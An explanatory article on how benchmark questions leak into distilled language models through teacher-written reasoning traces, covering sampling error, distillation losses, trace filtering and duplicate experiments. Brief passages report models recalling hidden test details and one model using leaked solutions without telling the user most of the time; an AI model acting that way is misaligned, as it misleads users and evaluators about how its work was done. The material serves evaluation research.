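# Benchmark contamination through teacher-written reasoning traces in distilled language models

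## What is benchmark contamination, and what does distillation add to it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Benchmark contamination is the presence of those questions, or information derived from them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can answer correctly because it saw this material in training, while readers of its score assume skill. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of two students who cannot be told apart by their exam scores because both got 92%, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key.

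Distillation means training one model on the output of another. The model that writes the training data is the teacher, and the model that learns from it, usually a smaller one, is the student. Many small open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, learn to reason this way. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) note in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that DeepSeek's R1 was the teacher for smaller Qwen and Llama models. Distillation adds a second way that test questions can affect a student's score, because the teacher may have learned from those questions before the student's developer used it.

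### A multiple-choice test and its margin of error

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in those fields wrote the questions so that a web search would not reveal the answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite spending an average of more than 30 minutes with unrestricted web access. Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65%.

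The benchmark comes in three nested sets. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, gives their sizes as 546 questions (Extended), 448 (Main) and 198 (Diamond). The nesting matters for contamination because a model trained on Main has been trained on every Diamond question. Diamond keeps only the questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. *USA* and Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, both report the 65% and 34% as Diamond figures, but they must belong to a larger set, because Diamond's selection rule would give the expert validators a score of 100%.

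Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average, or 49 to 50 of the 198 questions. Frontier models have long scored higher. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out, and Artificial Analysis now lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". But the four small student models that Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues tested, with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, scored from 24.2% to 29.3% before any distillation. Developers who start with such models typically report a rise of a few points, and whether that rise is meaningful depends first on the sampling error.

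A benchmark's questions are a sample from the much larger stock that someone could have written, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, the typical size of that difference, for tests marked right or wrong:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a model that scores 26% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.26 × 0.74 / 198) ≈ 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 20% to about 32%, and the score expected from pure guessing is well inside that range.

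The difference between two scores is affected by the error in both. Suppose a student scores 26% before training and 31% after, with standard errors of 3.1 and 3.3 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 4.5 points, so the gain would have to reach about 9 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. That calculation ignores that both scores come from the same questions. A paired analysis takes the difference question by question, which removes the variation the two models share. If the correlation between the two sets of marks is 0.5, the standard error falls to 3.2 points and the threshold to a little over 6. The correlation is probably weaker near the guessing floor, because two models that mostly guess will seldom agree on which questions are easy.

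Averaging repeated runs also reduces the standard error. Epoch AI, a research organisation with its own evaluation programme, tests most models on GPQA Diamond 16 times and averages the scores. This would cut the standard error to 0.8 points for a model that guessed every answer, because all of its error comes from luck in answering. For a model that knows some of the answers, the choice of questions also contributes error that more runs can't remove, and Epoch AI reports standard errors of 2 to 3 points for leading models.

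Evaluation settings and answer format can also change scores without any leakage. Epoch AI obtained 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose developer had reported 65%, and attributes the difference to evaluation settings. A before-and-after comparison therefore needs the same prompt and sampling settings for both measurements. Epoch AI also gives no credit for answers in the wrong format, which put three older chat models at 13% to 15%, far below the score expected from guessing. A student model can gain ten points just by learning the required format.

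### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In soft-label distillation the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. The textbook treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training drives down, in a form that amounts to this:

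L(θ) = E_x [ Σ_t D( p_T(· | x_<t) ‖ p_θ(· | x_<t) ) ]

In this formula, x is a text, x_<t is the part of it before position t, and p_T and p_θ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. D measures how far apart two distributions are, and is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The formula sums the differences between the two models' predictions at every position in a text, then averages over texts. Developers often flatten both distributions first, using a setting called the temperature, so that the student also learns how the teacher ranks the less likely tokens.

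Soft labels require access to the teacher's probabilities, but the companies behind closed models generally release only text; *SODA* (2026) names GPT-5 and Claude as examples. Developers who distill from such models are left with sequence distillation, in which they sample text from the teacher and train the student on it. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced the method for machine translation in three steps: train a teacher, run it over the whole training set, and train the student on the output. In the formula above, the teacher's distribution is replaced by one that assigns probability 1 to the token the teacher produced. The loss at that position becomes −log p_θ(token), which is the same loss used in ordinary fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples.

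It is tempting to think of text as a filter that lets skills through and holds everything else back. The mathematics gives no such assurance. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, point out that the loss on sampled tokens is an unbiased estimate of the cross-entropy between teacher and student, and cross-entropy splits into two parts:

−Σ_a p_T(a) log p_θ(a) = KL( p_T ‖ p_θ ) + H(p_T)

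The last term, the teacher's entropy, does not depend on the student, so training cannot change it. Sequence distillation with unlimited text therefore has the same objective as soft-label distillation by KL divergence. With a finite amount of text, the two methods can produce different students, and a single sampled token carries much less information than a full distribution. Even so, anything that shapes the teacher's probabilities on the chosen prompts can in principle influence the student through the text.

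When the skill to transfer is reasoning, the text includes the teacher's working. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, describe each training record as a triple (q, c, a). The question is q. The reasoning trace c is the step-by-step working that the teacher writes before its final answer, and a is that answer. Developers collect questions from many sources, sample traces and answers from one or more teachers, and keep a selection. If y_1 to y_N are the tokens of the trace followed by the answer, the student's loss on one record is

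L = −Σ_t log p_θ( y_t | y_<t, q ), with t running from 1 to N.

The loss is higher when the student assigns a lower probability to each token of the teacher's text, given the question and the preceding tokens, and it weights every token equally. If 2,000 tokens of reasoning precede a one-letter answer, 2,000 of the 2,001 terms in the loss come from the reasoning. The student is therefore trained to reproduce anything the reasoning contains about a test item, such as why a tempting option is wrong, just as it is trained to reproduce the answer.

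### Copies, paraphrases and semantic duplicates

Contaminating items vary in how closely they match the test item. An exact duplicate contains the test item word for word, apart from formatting. A paraphrase asks the same question in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) define a semantic duplicate as an item that may look quite different from the test item but shares its logical core, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. Their example comes from MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks, one of which asks for a function that flattens a nested list. In the training data of the open model Olmo 3, they found a function that does this by recursion, whereas the benchmark's own solution uses a stack and shares almost no lines with it.

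The meaning of "semantic" varies in this literature. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) uses it in a narrower sense, for paraphrases and equivalent rewritings. The paper also recognises a looser category, domain-level contamination, in which the training items come from roughly the same distribution as the test, as when someone splits a benchmark at random and trains on one half.

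Whether that last case counts as contamination is debatable, since training on one part of a dataset and testing on another is the standard way to measure generalization in machine learning. Angulo and colleagues offer a usable criterion: prior access becomes contamination when it lets a system reach its score by means other than the claimed capability. A student model that trains on half of GPQA and improves on the other half has learned something, but if the improvement is limited to GPQA, its developer cannot honestly present it as better scientific reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term "shallow generalization" for gains that extend to unseen items of the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

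### The second place where leakage can occur

When a developer trains a model directly on collected text, test items can leak into training only through that text. The developer holds the text and can search it for test items and remove the matches, which is called decontamination. Distillation adds a second place where leakage can occur, the teacher's own training, which the student's developer usually cannot inspect. Angulo and colleagues designed a disclosure form for benchmark scores that accepts "unknown" as an entry. They consider this often the truthful entry for closed models, because querying such a model cannot prove that its training data were free of test items. The same uncertainty applies to a student distilled from a closed teacher.

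*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) lists distillation among the indirect ways that even gated benchmarks may enter training data. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) contaminated their teachers on purpose, but they stress that researchers can unwittingly inflate a student's score just by choosing a teacher whose training data they do not know.

Test knowledge can reach the student by three routes:

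1. Test items sit among the questions that the developer puts to the teacher, copied or reworded, and the teacher supplies worked solutions to them.
2. The developer's questions are clean, but the teacher writes test content itself, in its traces or in new practice questions. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) counts distilled samples and synthetic data among the material that can still point to the right answers after a developer has deleted the original items.
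3. The student's data hold nothing about the test, yet training on a contaminated teacher's unrelated outputs raises the student's score. This is data laundering. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues report it even for sequences of numbers, and Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, found that soft labels can carry memorized facts between small networks.

A perfect search of the student's training data would find copied questions and test content written by the teacher, but it would miss data laundering, because in that case the data contains no test items.

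### What a measured gain consists of

A student's improvement on a benchmark is a sum of three parts:

measured gain = real gain + inflation + noise

Inflation is the part of the gain that would disappear on equally hard questions unaffected by leakage. Noise is the sampling error worked out above, and it can be negative. One way to separate the terms is to compare the student with a second student that starts from the same model and trains on the same amount of similar data without the leak. The second student's improvement estimates the real gain, and the difference between the two students' scores estimates the inflation, each with its own sampling error. Chai and colleagues build such pairs by fine-tuning one starting model twice, with and without benchmark items, on equal numbers of samples. In distillation, the corresponding comparison is a clean-teacher control, which is a student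 trained in the same way from a teacher that never saw the test. Researchers who contaminate a teacher themselves can easily create this control, but outsiders can't do so for a commercial teacher because they can't retrain it without the test.

If a student's score rises from 26% to 31% after distillation, the gain could be five points of real improvement, or one point of real improvement, two of inflation from contamination and two of noise. More questions and more runs reduce the noise but not the inflation. Contamination already present in the student before distillation raises both scores, so it mostly cancels out of the gain but remains in the final score. Real improvement also doesn't have to mean more knowledge of the subject. A student that has only learned the required answer format keeps its advantage on fresh questions, so its gain counts as real even though it has learned no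 chemistry.

These distinctions matter for safety because evaluators use multiple-choice scores in biology, chemistry and computer security to judge what an open model has learned in hazardous fields, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. An inflated score makes the model look more dangerous than it is. An evaluator who dismisses a real gain as leakage will underestimate the danger. Evaluators cannot correct either mistake from the score alone.

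## How do test questions get into the traces a teacher writes?

To distill reasoning, a developer usually collects or generates questions, samples traces from the teacher, keeps those that reach the right answer, rewrites them in a uniform style and trains the student on the result. Test content can enter with the questions, in the teacher's answers or during the rewriting. Discarding incorrect traces adds no test content, but it raises the share of test content in the remaining data.

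### Collecting questions

Many question collections start from free online material, such as exam archives, textbooks and homework forums, and benchmark writers use the same sources. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, takes material from university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in its April 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) for Claude Mythos Preview that it had found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in its training data, mostly by way of textbooks, homework-help sites and document crawls. It left MMMU-Pro results out of the card because it had no good way to estimate the effect on the score. A student model's developer who gathers exam questions from the web can pick up test items in the same way, without opening the benchmark.

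The teacher will write a worked solution to any test question on the developer's list, even if the teacher has not memorized that question.

Finished solutions circulate online too. Anthropic reports in its Claude Opus 4.5 system card that material from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) stayed in the training corpus despite targeted efforts to remove it. AIME is a high-school competition that developers use as a benchmark, and the remaining material included rephrased questions, official solutions and answers written by models. A developer who collects solved problems from the web may therefore also collect traces that an earlier model wrote about test questions.

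### Questions written by the teacher

Good public questions are limited, so developers also ask the teacher to write new ones, often by showing it a few examples and requesting more of the same kind. The teacher draws on what it learned in training, so if its training data included a benchmark, some of the new questions may be benchmark questions with the details changed.

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang et al., 2023) reports finding reworded benchmark items in synthetic data generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton et al., 2024) lists synthetic data among three ways that code benchmarks leak. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao et al., 2026) names online discussion of the questions and distillation on synthetic samples as the two ways that reworded test items enter training by accident.

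Lan and colleagues count a reworded item as contamination if its meaning, logical structure and answer all match the test item's. They count questions with the same structure but different numbers as clean, and use them as their uncontaminated comparison set. Spiesberger and colleagues would call these questions semantic duplicates. This difference complicates audits of distillation sets, because a teacher asked for variations on an example will produce many such questions.

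Current models can write out test questions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents this for 500 programming tasks taken from bug reports in open-source Python projects. Each task comes with hidden tests and a reference fix that a human programmer wrote. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task, varying its approach over up to 15 turns. Because GPT-5 knew the reference fix, OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. Staff also reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

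All three models reproduced parts of some tasks. GPT-5.2 saw only a snippet of one task's description and gave the fix, including the class, the method and the new condition. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's identifier and wrote out details of both the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers. A recalled question can be slightly reworded even when the prompt demands the text character for character, as this one did. Gemini gave the report's title as "UsernameValidator allows trailing newlines", while the original refers to a "trailing newline in usernames".

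These prompts named the benchmark and asked for its contents. The results don't measure how often a developer gets an old question when asking for new ones, which is the ordinary case.

Smaller open models, which often serve as students and sometimes as teachers, have the same ability. The Decoder reported a 2025 experiment in which researchers showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The model reconstructed the missing part 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the cut-off problems. The corresponding rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a benchmark released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's completion rate fell to zero.

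A model's ability to complete a text does not quite prove that the exact text was in its training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) removed memorized passages from a training corpus and retrained the model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Many of the passages it completed had near-duplicates left in the corpus, and others followed a simple pattern such as counting. The distinction hardly matters for distillation, since a teacher that learned a test question from a near-copy can still write it into a student's data.

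### How much have frontier models memorized?

BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are hard to find even with web search, so a model with neither tools nor reasoning should answer few of them. Claude Mythos Preview scored 24.0% under those conditions. Some of its responses were long and contained real deduction, so Anthropic also scored only the responses of up to 5,000 tokens, of which 15.1% were correct. Anthropic considers 15.1% a better upper bound on memorization.

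Near-perfect scores are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on the 2025 AIME, and Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the result. Even recent questions may be in a model's training data. In September 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on 49 research-level mathematics problems drawn from the abstracts of papers posted that June. The model's training data also ran to June, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says that it may have included some of the abstracts.

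But a model that has seen test questions in training does not always rely on memorized answers. Most of the question-and-answer pairs in CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark about scientific charts, were in Mythos Preview's training corpus. Anthropic rewrote 100 of the questions so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, as did the Google and OpenAI models that Anthropic tested. If the models had been relying on memorized answers, their scores should have dropped.

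These examples come from mathematics, code, charts and web search. None involves a teacher recalling a GPQA question, and the rates could be higher or lower when a developer distills for science questions.

The same September 2026 card lists synthetic data generated by other models among the training sources of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Today's teachers are therefore partly students themselves, and any test content in the text those earlier models wrote could have reached them and may reach their own students.

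### Canary strings

Benchmark authors have tried to prevent this contamination with canary strings, which are long, unique sequences of characters. They put a string in their files so that developers can recognise the files and leave them out of training. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, popularised the idea in 2022, and many later benchmarks include its string in their own files. The characters are arbitrary, so a model that can write them out almost certainly had them in its training data.

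*Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as models that can reproduce the canary string. An earlier post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, suggests that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data, because the string appeared in Gemini 3.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because people also put the string in blog posts about evaluations. Google searches for the text of benchmark questions instead of filtering on the string. A commenter on the canary post with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method, since it also catches questions that people have copied without the string. The post's author replied that a search for known questions misses any benchmark Google did not think to include. Both may be right, and using the two methods together would take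 little extra work. Claude Opus 4.5 is a stranger case, because it learned the BIG-bench string even though Anthropic says that it drops documents containing it. Anthropic does not explain how this happened.

*Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024) quotes another post reporting that the base version of GPT-4 perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested. This is better evidence of contamination than the canary string alone.

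Once a teacher has learned the test items, a canary string no longer helps detect them in its traces. The string is in the benchmark's file, but the teacher's solution to a test question will not normally include it, so a student's developer who searches the traces for canaries will usually find nothing. Anthropic suggests that people who run public evaluations also attach canary strings to the models' responses. This would help with traces that evaluators post online, but not with those that a developer samples privately from the teacher.

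### Recall inside the reasoning

A model that can recite a canary string or a bug fix on request has stored that text. For distillation, it matters more whether a teacher reproduces stored test content while solving a problem, because the student trains on what the teacher writes then. Three of the published examples address this question.

The clearest example is from OpenAI. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them concerned Django, a web framework, and its hidden tests required a new parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its chain of thought, the reasoning it produced before acting, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2 and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It then implemented the parameter. It had recalled Django's release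 notes, which are public and which any programmer might know, and not necessarily the benchmark item, but the effect on the score was the same.

Anthropic published a different kind of example, an AIME problem that Claude Opus 4.5 answered correctly after incorrect working. The problem asks for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has 2025 as its least common multiple. The answer is m + n, where m/n is the probability in lowest terms. The model correctly counted 27,904 suitable subsets out of 32,768. It then subtracted one for the empty set, which the count had already excluded, to get 27,903/32,768. In its last line, it added the numerator and denominator and gave the total as 237, although they sum to 60,671.

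The correct answer is 237, because 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128. The model had been one mistaken step away from it. Anthropic reads the sudden jump as a sign of memorization, and it found AIME solutions in the training corpus, which supports that reading, though the model may have worked out the right fraction internally without writing it down. The jump occurred in the visible reply rather than in the model's private thinking, which was one line long, so a developer who buys text from a closed model would receive it.

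In the third example, Claude Mythos Preview derived, built and tested its own fix for a SWE-bench problem, then appeared to recall the reference solution at the end. Its final code contained that solution's exact helper functions. Anthropic used an automated auditor to estimate how often such memorization had affected the results. At a deliberately sensitive setting, the auditor flagged between 8% and 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench versions. Removing them narrowed the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points, so memorization explained little of the improvement.

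### What a student learns from derived and recalled answers

A trace that derives its answer trains the student differently from one that recalls it, even when both end with the same answer. The final answer adds the term −log p_θ(a | q, c) to the student's loss, where q is the question, c the reasoning and a the answer. If the reasoning leads to the answer, the student can reduce this term by learning to draw the conclusion from the steps, and can reduce the terms for the steps by learning how to take them. Both skills carry over to other questions.

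In the AIME trace, the last line of working does not lead to the final answer, 237, so the student can predict that answer only from the question. Training on this record strengthens a direct link between the question and the answer, which Lan and colleagues call a shortcut mapping. It also teaches the student, very slightly, that a stated total need not equal the sum of the numbers being added.

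Most recalled answers are probably harder to spot. A teacher that has memorized the correct option of a multiple-choice chemistry question can write a smooth argument for it, since it is usually easy to find some argument for any one of four options. If the argument is sound, the student learns real chemistry, but chemistry selected because it appears on the test. The argument may also be plausible but wrong, in which case the student learns a false rule along with the correct answer.

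Accuracy alone does not show which of these has happened. Lan and colleagues compared accuracy on contaminated and clean questions while progressively reducing the reasoning a model could use. The gap widened as the reasoning shrank and was largest when the model had to answer immediately. With its full reasoning, a contaminated model also solves many clean questions, which hides the advantage that memory gives it on the contaminated ones.

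A developer also can't rely on the teacher to report where an answer came from. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks with the solution left somewhere in the working environment, for instance in a newer release of the same package. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. The model was copying from a file rather than from memory, but the result makes it hard to assume that an answer was derived just because the trace doesn't mention a source.

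### Keeping only the correct traces

Developers normally discard traces whose final answer is wrong. This improves the data but also raises the share of memorized questions in it, because the teacher answers them correctly more often.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 questions and the teacher has memorized 5% of them. It answers 95% of the memorized questions correctly and 50% of the rest. (The figures are invented for illustration.) With one trace per question, 475 of the 500 memorized questions survive, along with 4,750 of the other 9,500. Memorized questions now make up 475 of 5,225, or 9.1%. In general, if m is the memorized share and a and b are the teacher's accuracies on memorized and other questions, the share after selection is

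m′ = m·a / ( m·a + (1 − m)·b )

The number of memorized questions has fallen slightly, from 500 to 475, but they now make up a larger share of the training set. A developer who needs 10,000 correct traces and keeps collecting from the same sources will end up with about 909 that answer memorized questions.

The effect depends mostly on b, the teacher's accuracy on questions it has not memorized. If the teacher answers 90% of those correctly, the memorized share rises only slightly, to 5.3%. If it answers 20% correctly, the share rises to 20%. Developers often prefer difficult questions because a student learns little from easy ones, but this lowers b.

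Sampling several traces per question can help or hurt. If a developer samples eight traces per question and keeps every correct one, they will have on average 7.6 for each memorized question and 4 for each unmemorized one. Keeping only one correct trace per question almost removes this imbalance if the teacher has an even chance of solving each unmemorized question on every attempt. If the teacher instead always solves half of the unmemorized questions and never solves the other half, extra attempts don't help, and memorized questions still make up about 9% of the kept traces.

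Errors in the answer key make selection worse. OpenAI had software engineers audit 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that one of its older models could not solve reliably, and 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function named "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the task description. A teacher that solves the stated problem will usually fail such a test, while one that remembers the original fix will pass. For these tasks b is close to zero, and nearly all the surviving traces will depend on memory or luck. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where its probes found fewer and milder cases of recall, but it has since estimated that about 30% of those tasks are broken too.

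The same thing happens when a multiple-choice question has a wrong answer key. The developer throws out the teacher's correct derivation and keeps the trace that agrees with the key.

### Rewriting and training

Before training, many developers have a model shorten the traces or put them into a common format. This model may have memorized test items and can introduce them even if the teacher was clean. It can also remove signs that the teacher recalled an answer. Given the AIME trace and its final answer, a competent rewriter would probably delete the extra subtraction and reduce the fraction to 109/128. The result would be a valid derivation, but the student would still be trained on a test question. Rewording also makes a trace less similar to the benchmark's text, so it is harder for filters to find.

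Researchers have measured how much memorized text passes from teacher to student for ordinary training text, but their results conflict. Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained translation teachers on between 12 and 48 million sentence pairs and had them translate the same source sentences. The teachers reproduced 18.4% of the original translations exactly. The researchers then trained students on only the teachers' output, and baseline models of the same size as the students on the original pairs.

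The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations than the baselines did, although the students had seen fewer than a fifth of them. They also showed 57% more extractive memorization, in which a model writes out a stored translation after seeing at most three quarters of the sentence. But the students were no more likely to reproduce translations that the teacher could produce only because it had trained on them. A memorized answer to an obscure test question is most like these translations.

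Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found that distilled students across three families of language models memorized less than half as much training data as models fine-tuned in the standard way. This result deserves more weight here than results from translation systems because the models are more like today's reasoning students. Sequence distillation still carries risk, however, because students trained on the teacher's text inherited 2.7 times as many teacher-specific examples as students trained on its probabilities, and developers can get only text from most closed teachers.

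## What does a student gain from paraphrased questions and answer patterns?

A student can score higher on a test without being able to recite any of it, either by learning from reworded versions of the questions or by learning what correct answers tend to look like. Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect of rewording in experiments that closely resemble distillation from leaked questions, with a strong teacher writing traces and a small student training on them.

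### Training on half of a benchmark

The student was Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters that does not reason at length before it answers. Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark into a "seen" half and an "unseen" half. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write a reasoning trace for each question in the seen half, or for an altered version of it, and fine-tuned the student on the results. They then tested the student on the original questions from both halves, sampling eight answers per question.

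They did this with three benchmarks. From MuSR they used 250 murder mysteries, long stories in which the model has to decide which of two suspects is guilty. A program builds each story from a tree of facts, so the researchers could make a semantic duplicate by generating a new story from the same tree, or from one with changes to branches that don't affect the solution. ZebraLogic consists of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, which they altered by paraphrasing the text, shuffling the clues or replacing whole categories (for example, colours with shapes). For MBPP, the set of short Python tasks, Opus wrote alternative solutions that pass the same tests.

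The researchers paired each benchmark with a control, a second benchmark meant to test similar skills: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic and HumanEval for MBPP. They also trained some students on "neighbours", texts from Olmo 3's training data that were as close as possible to the benchmark questions without being duplicates. They measured closeness with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

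| Benchmark and training data | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, no fine-tuning | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (three kinds) | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| MuSR, neighbours (two sources) | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic, no fine-tuning | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
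| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates (four kinds) | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 49.3–50.7 |
| ZebraLogic, neighbours | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP, no fine-tuning | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP, neighbours | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

Accuracy on MuSR rose by about 20 points whether the student trained on the original mysteries or on rewritten ones, and it rose as much on unseen mysteries as on seen ones.

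ZebraLogic behaved differently. Exact duplicates helped on both halves, but most of the altered puzzles made almost no difference, and the version that combined all three changes cost the student more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes moved both the puzzles and the teacher's traces too far from the test. The unseen half is also a poor hold-out here, because the data for Olmo 3's last training stage already contained at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic word for word. (Its developers have since fixed the error.)

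On MBPP, exact duplicates added 16.6 points on the seen half and 2.4 on the unseen half, as expected from memorization. Semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on the seen half and 7.2 on the unseen half. Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the 7.2-point gain is not statistically significant in an unpaired comparison, though it might be in a paired one. The MuSR gains are more than five standard errors from zero.

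### Why a gain on unseen questions can still mislead

Evaluators who discover that some test questions leaked usually delete them and score the model on the rest. On MuSR, this would not remove the effect of the leak. After the 125 seen mysteries were deleted, the student would still score 86% to 88% on the others, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that leakage had played no part.

The way MuSR is built probably explains this. The program gives the suspects branches for means, motive and opportunity, and adds suspicious facts that have no bearing on guilt. A student that has learned to check for means, motive and opportunity and ignore the other suspicious facts has a method for every mystery the program can write, including those the student has never seen. The method may help little with detective stories from other sources, and even less with other kinds of reasoning.

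The controls used to test whether the skill was this narrow are weak. Olmo 3 scored 28.3% on TrueDetective before training, and guessing scores about 24%. At that level each score has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so an improvement of several points could go undetected. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and there is no obvious reason practice at logic puzzles should help with them. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the flat control scores only weak evidence against transfer.

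HumanEval is the control that best matches its benchmark, since both it and MBPP ask for short Python functions, and it is also the one whose score changed. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a real improvement in programming. After training on exact duplicates, it was 49.2%. The evidence for shallow generalization therefore comes mainly from MuSR, where the gain is clear but the control could hardly have detected transfer.

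### Were the neighbours a fair comparison?

Students that trained on neighbours gained little or nothing, and on ZebraLogic they lost 14 points. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that duplication causes the gains and that a shared topic is not enough. This is plausible because a text can be about the same subject as a test question without containing the steps that solve it.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears, though. The researchers searched Olmo 3's data for MuSR and found no mysteries of that type, and the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4, where 1 is identical. Most of ZebraLogic's neighbours were much easier puzzles. Only MBPP had neighbours that closely resembled the test. Its unseen score was 48.8% after training on neighbours and 53.6% after training on duplicates, a difference well within the error. If the neighbours kept the answers they had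 in the corpus, the two groups of students also learned from different teachers.

The MuSR results themselves, however, suggest that similar items can help a great deal when they share the test's underlying template, which an embedding search will not necessarily find. The training stories raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 20 points, although each came from a different tree and so was similar to the test mysteries but not a duplicate.

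This matters for tests such as GPQA, whose questions come from many experts in three sciences and have no common template. MBPP is probably a better guide to such tests than MuSR, even though it tests programming. If a distillation set contained copies of 20 of the 198 Diamond questions, and each copy raised accuracy on its own question by MBPP's 16.6 points, the total score would rise by 1.7 points, too little to notice. If it contained copies of all 198, the score would rise by 16.6 points. This is an extrapolation, since Spiesberger and colleagues did not fine-tune on any science or security multiple-choice test.

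### Duplicates at a natural rate

A student trained only on duplicates sees a much higher proportion of them than any real distillation set would contain, unless someone were cheating. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore estimated a natural rate from Olmo 3's training data. For a typical MBPP task, they found that about 40% of the closest 0.1% of texts were semantic duplicates, which works out to about 4 duplicates of the task per 10,000 training examples.

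They then applied this rate to MuSR. They started with 10,000 clean examples of ordinary fine-tuning data and replaced 500 of them with four semantic duplicates of each of the 125 seen mysteries. Three base models (models that have not yet had instruction training) went through this mixture ten times, and copies of them went through the clean data. Accuracy on unseen mysteries at the end was:

| Model | Clean data (%) | With semantic duplicates (%) | Difference (points) |
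|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0 | 62.4 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0 | 68.9 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3 | 74.7 | 11.4 |

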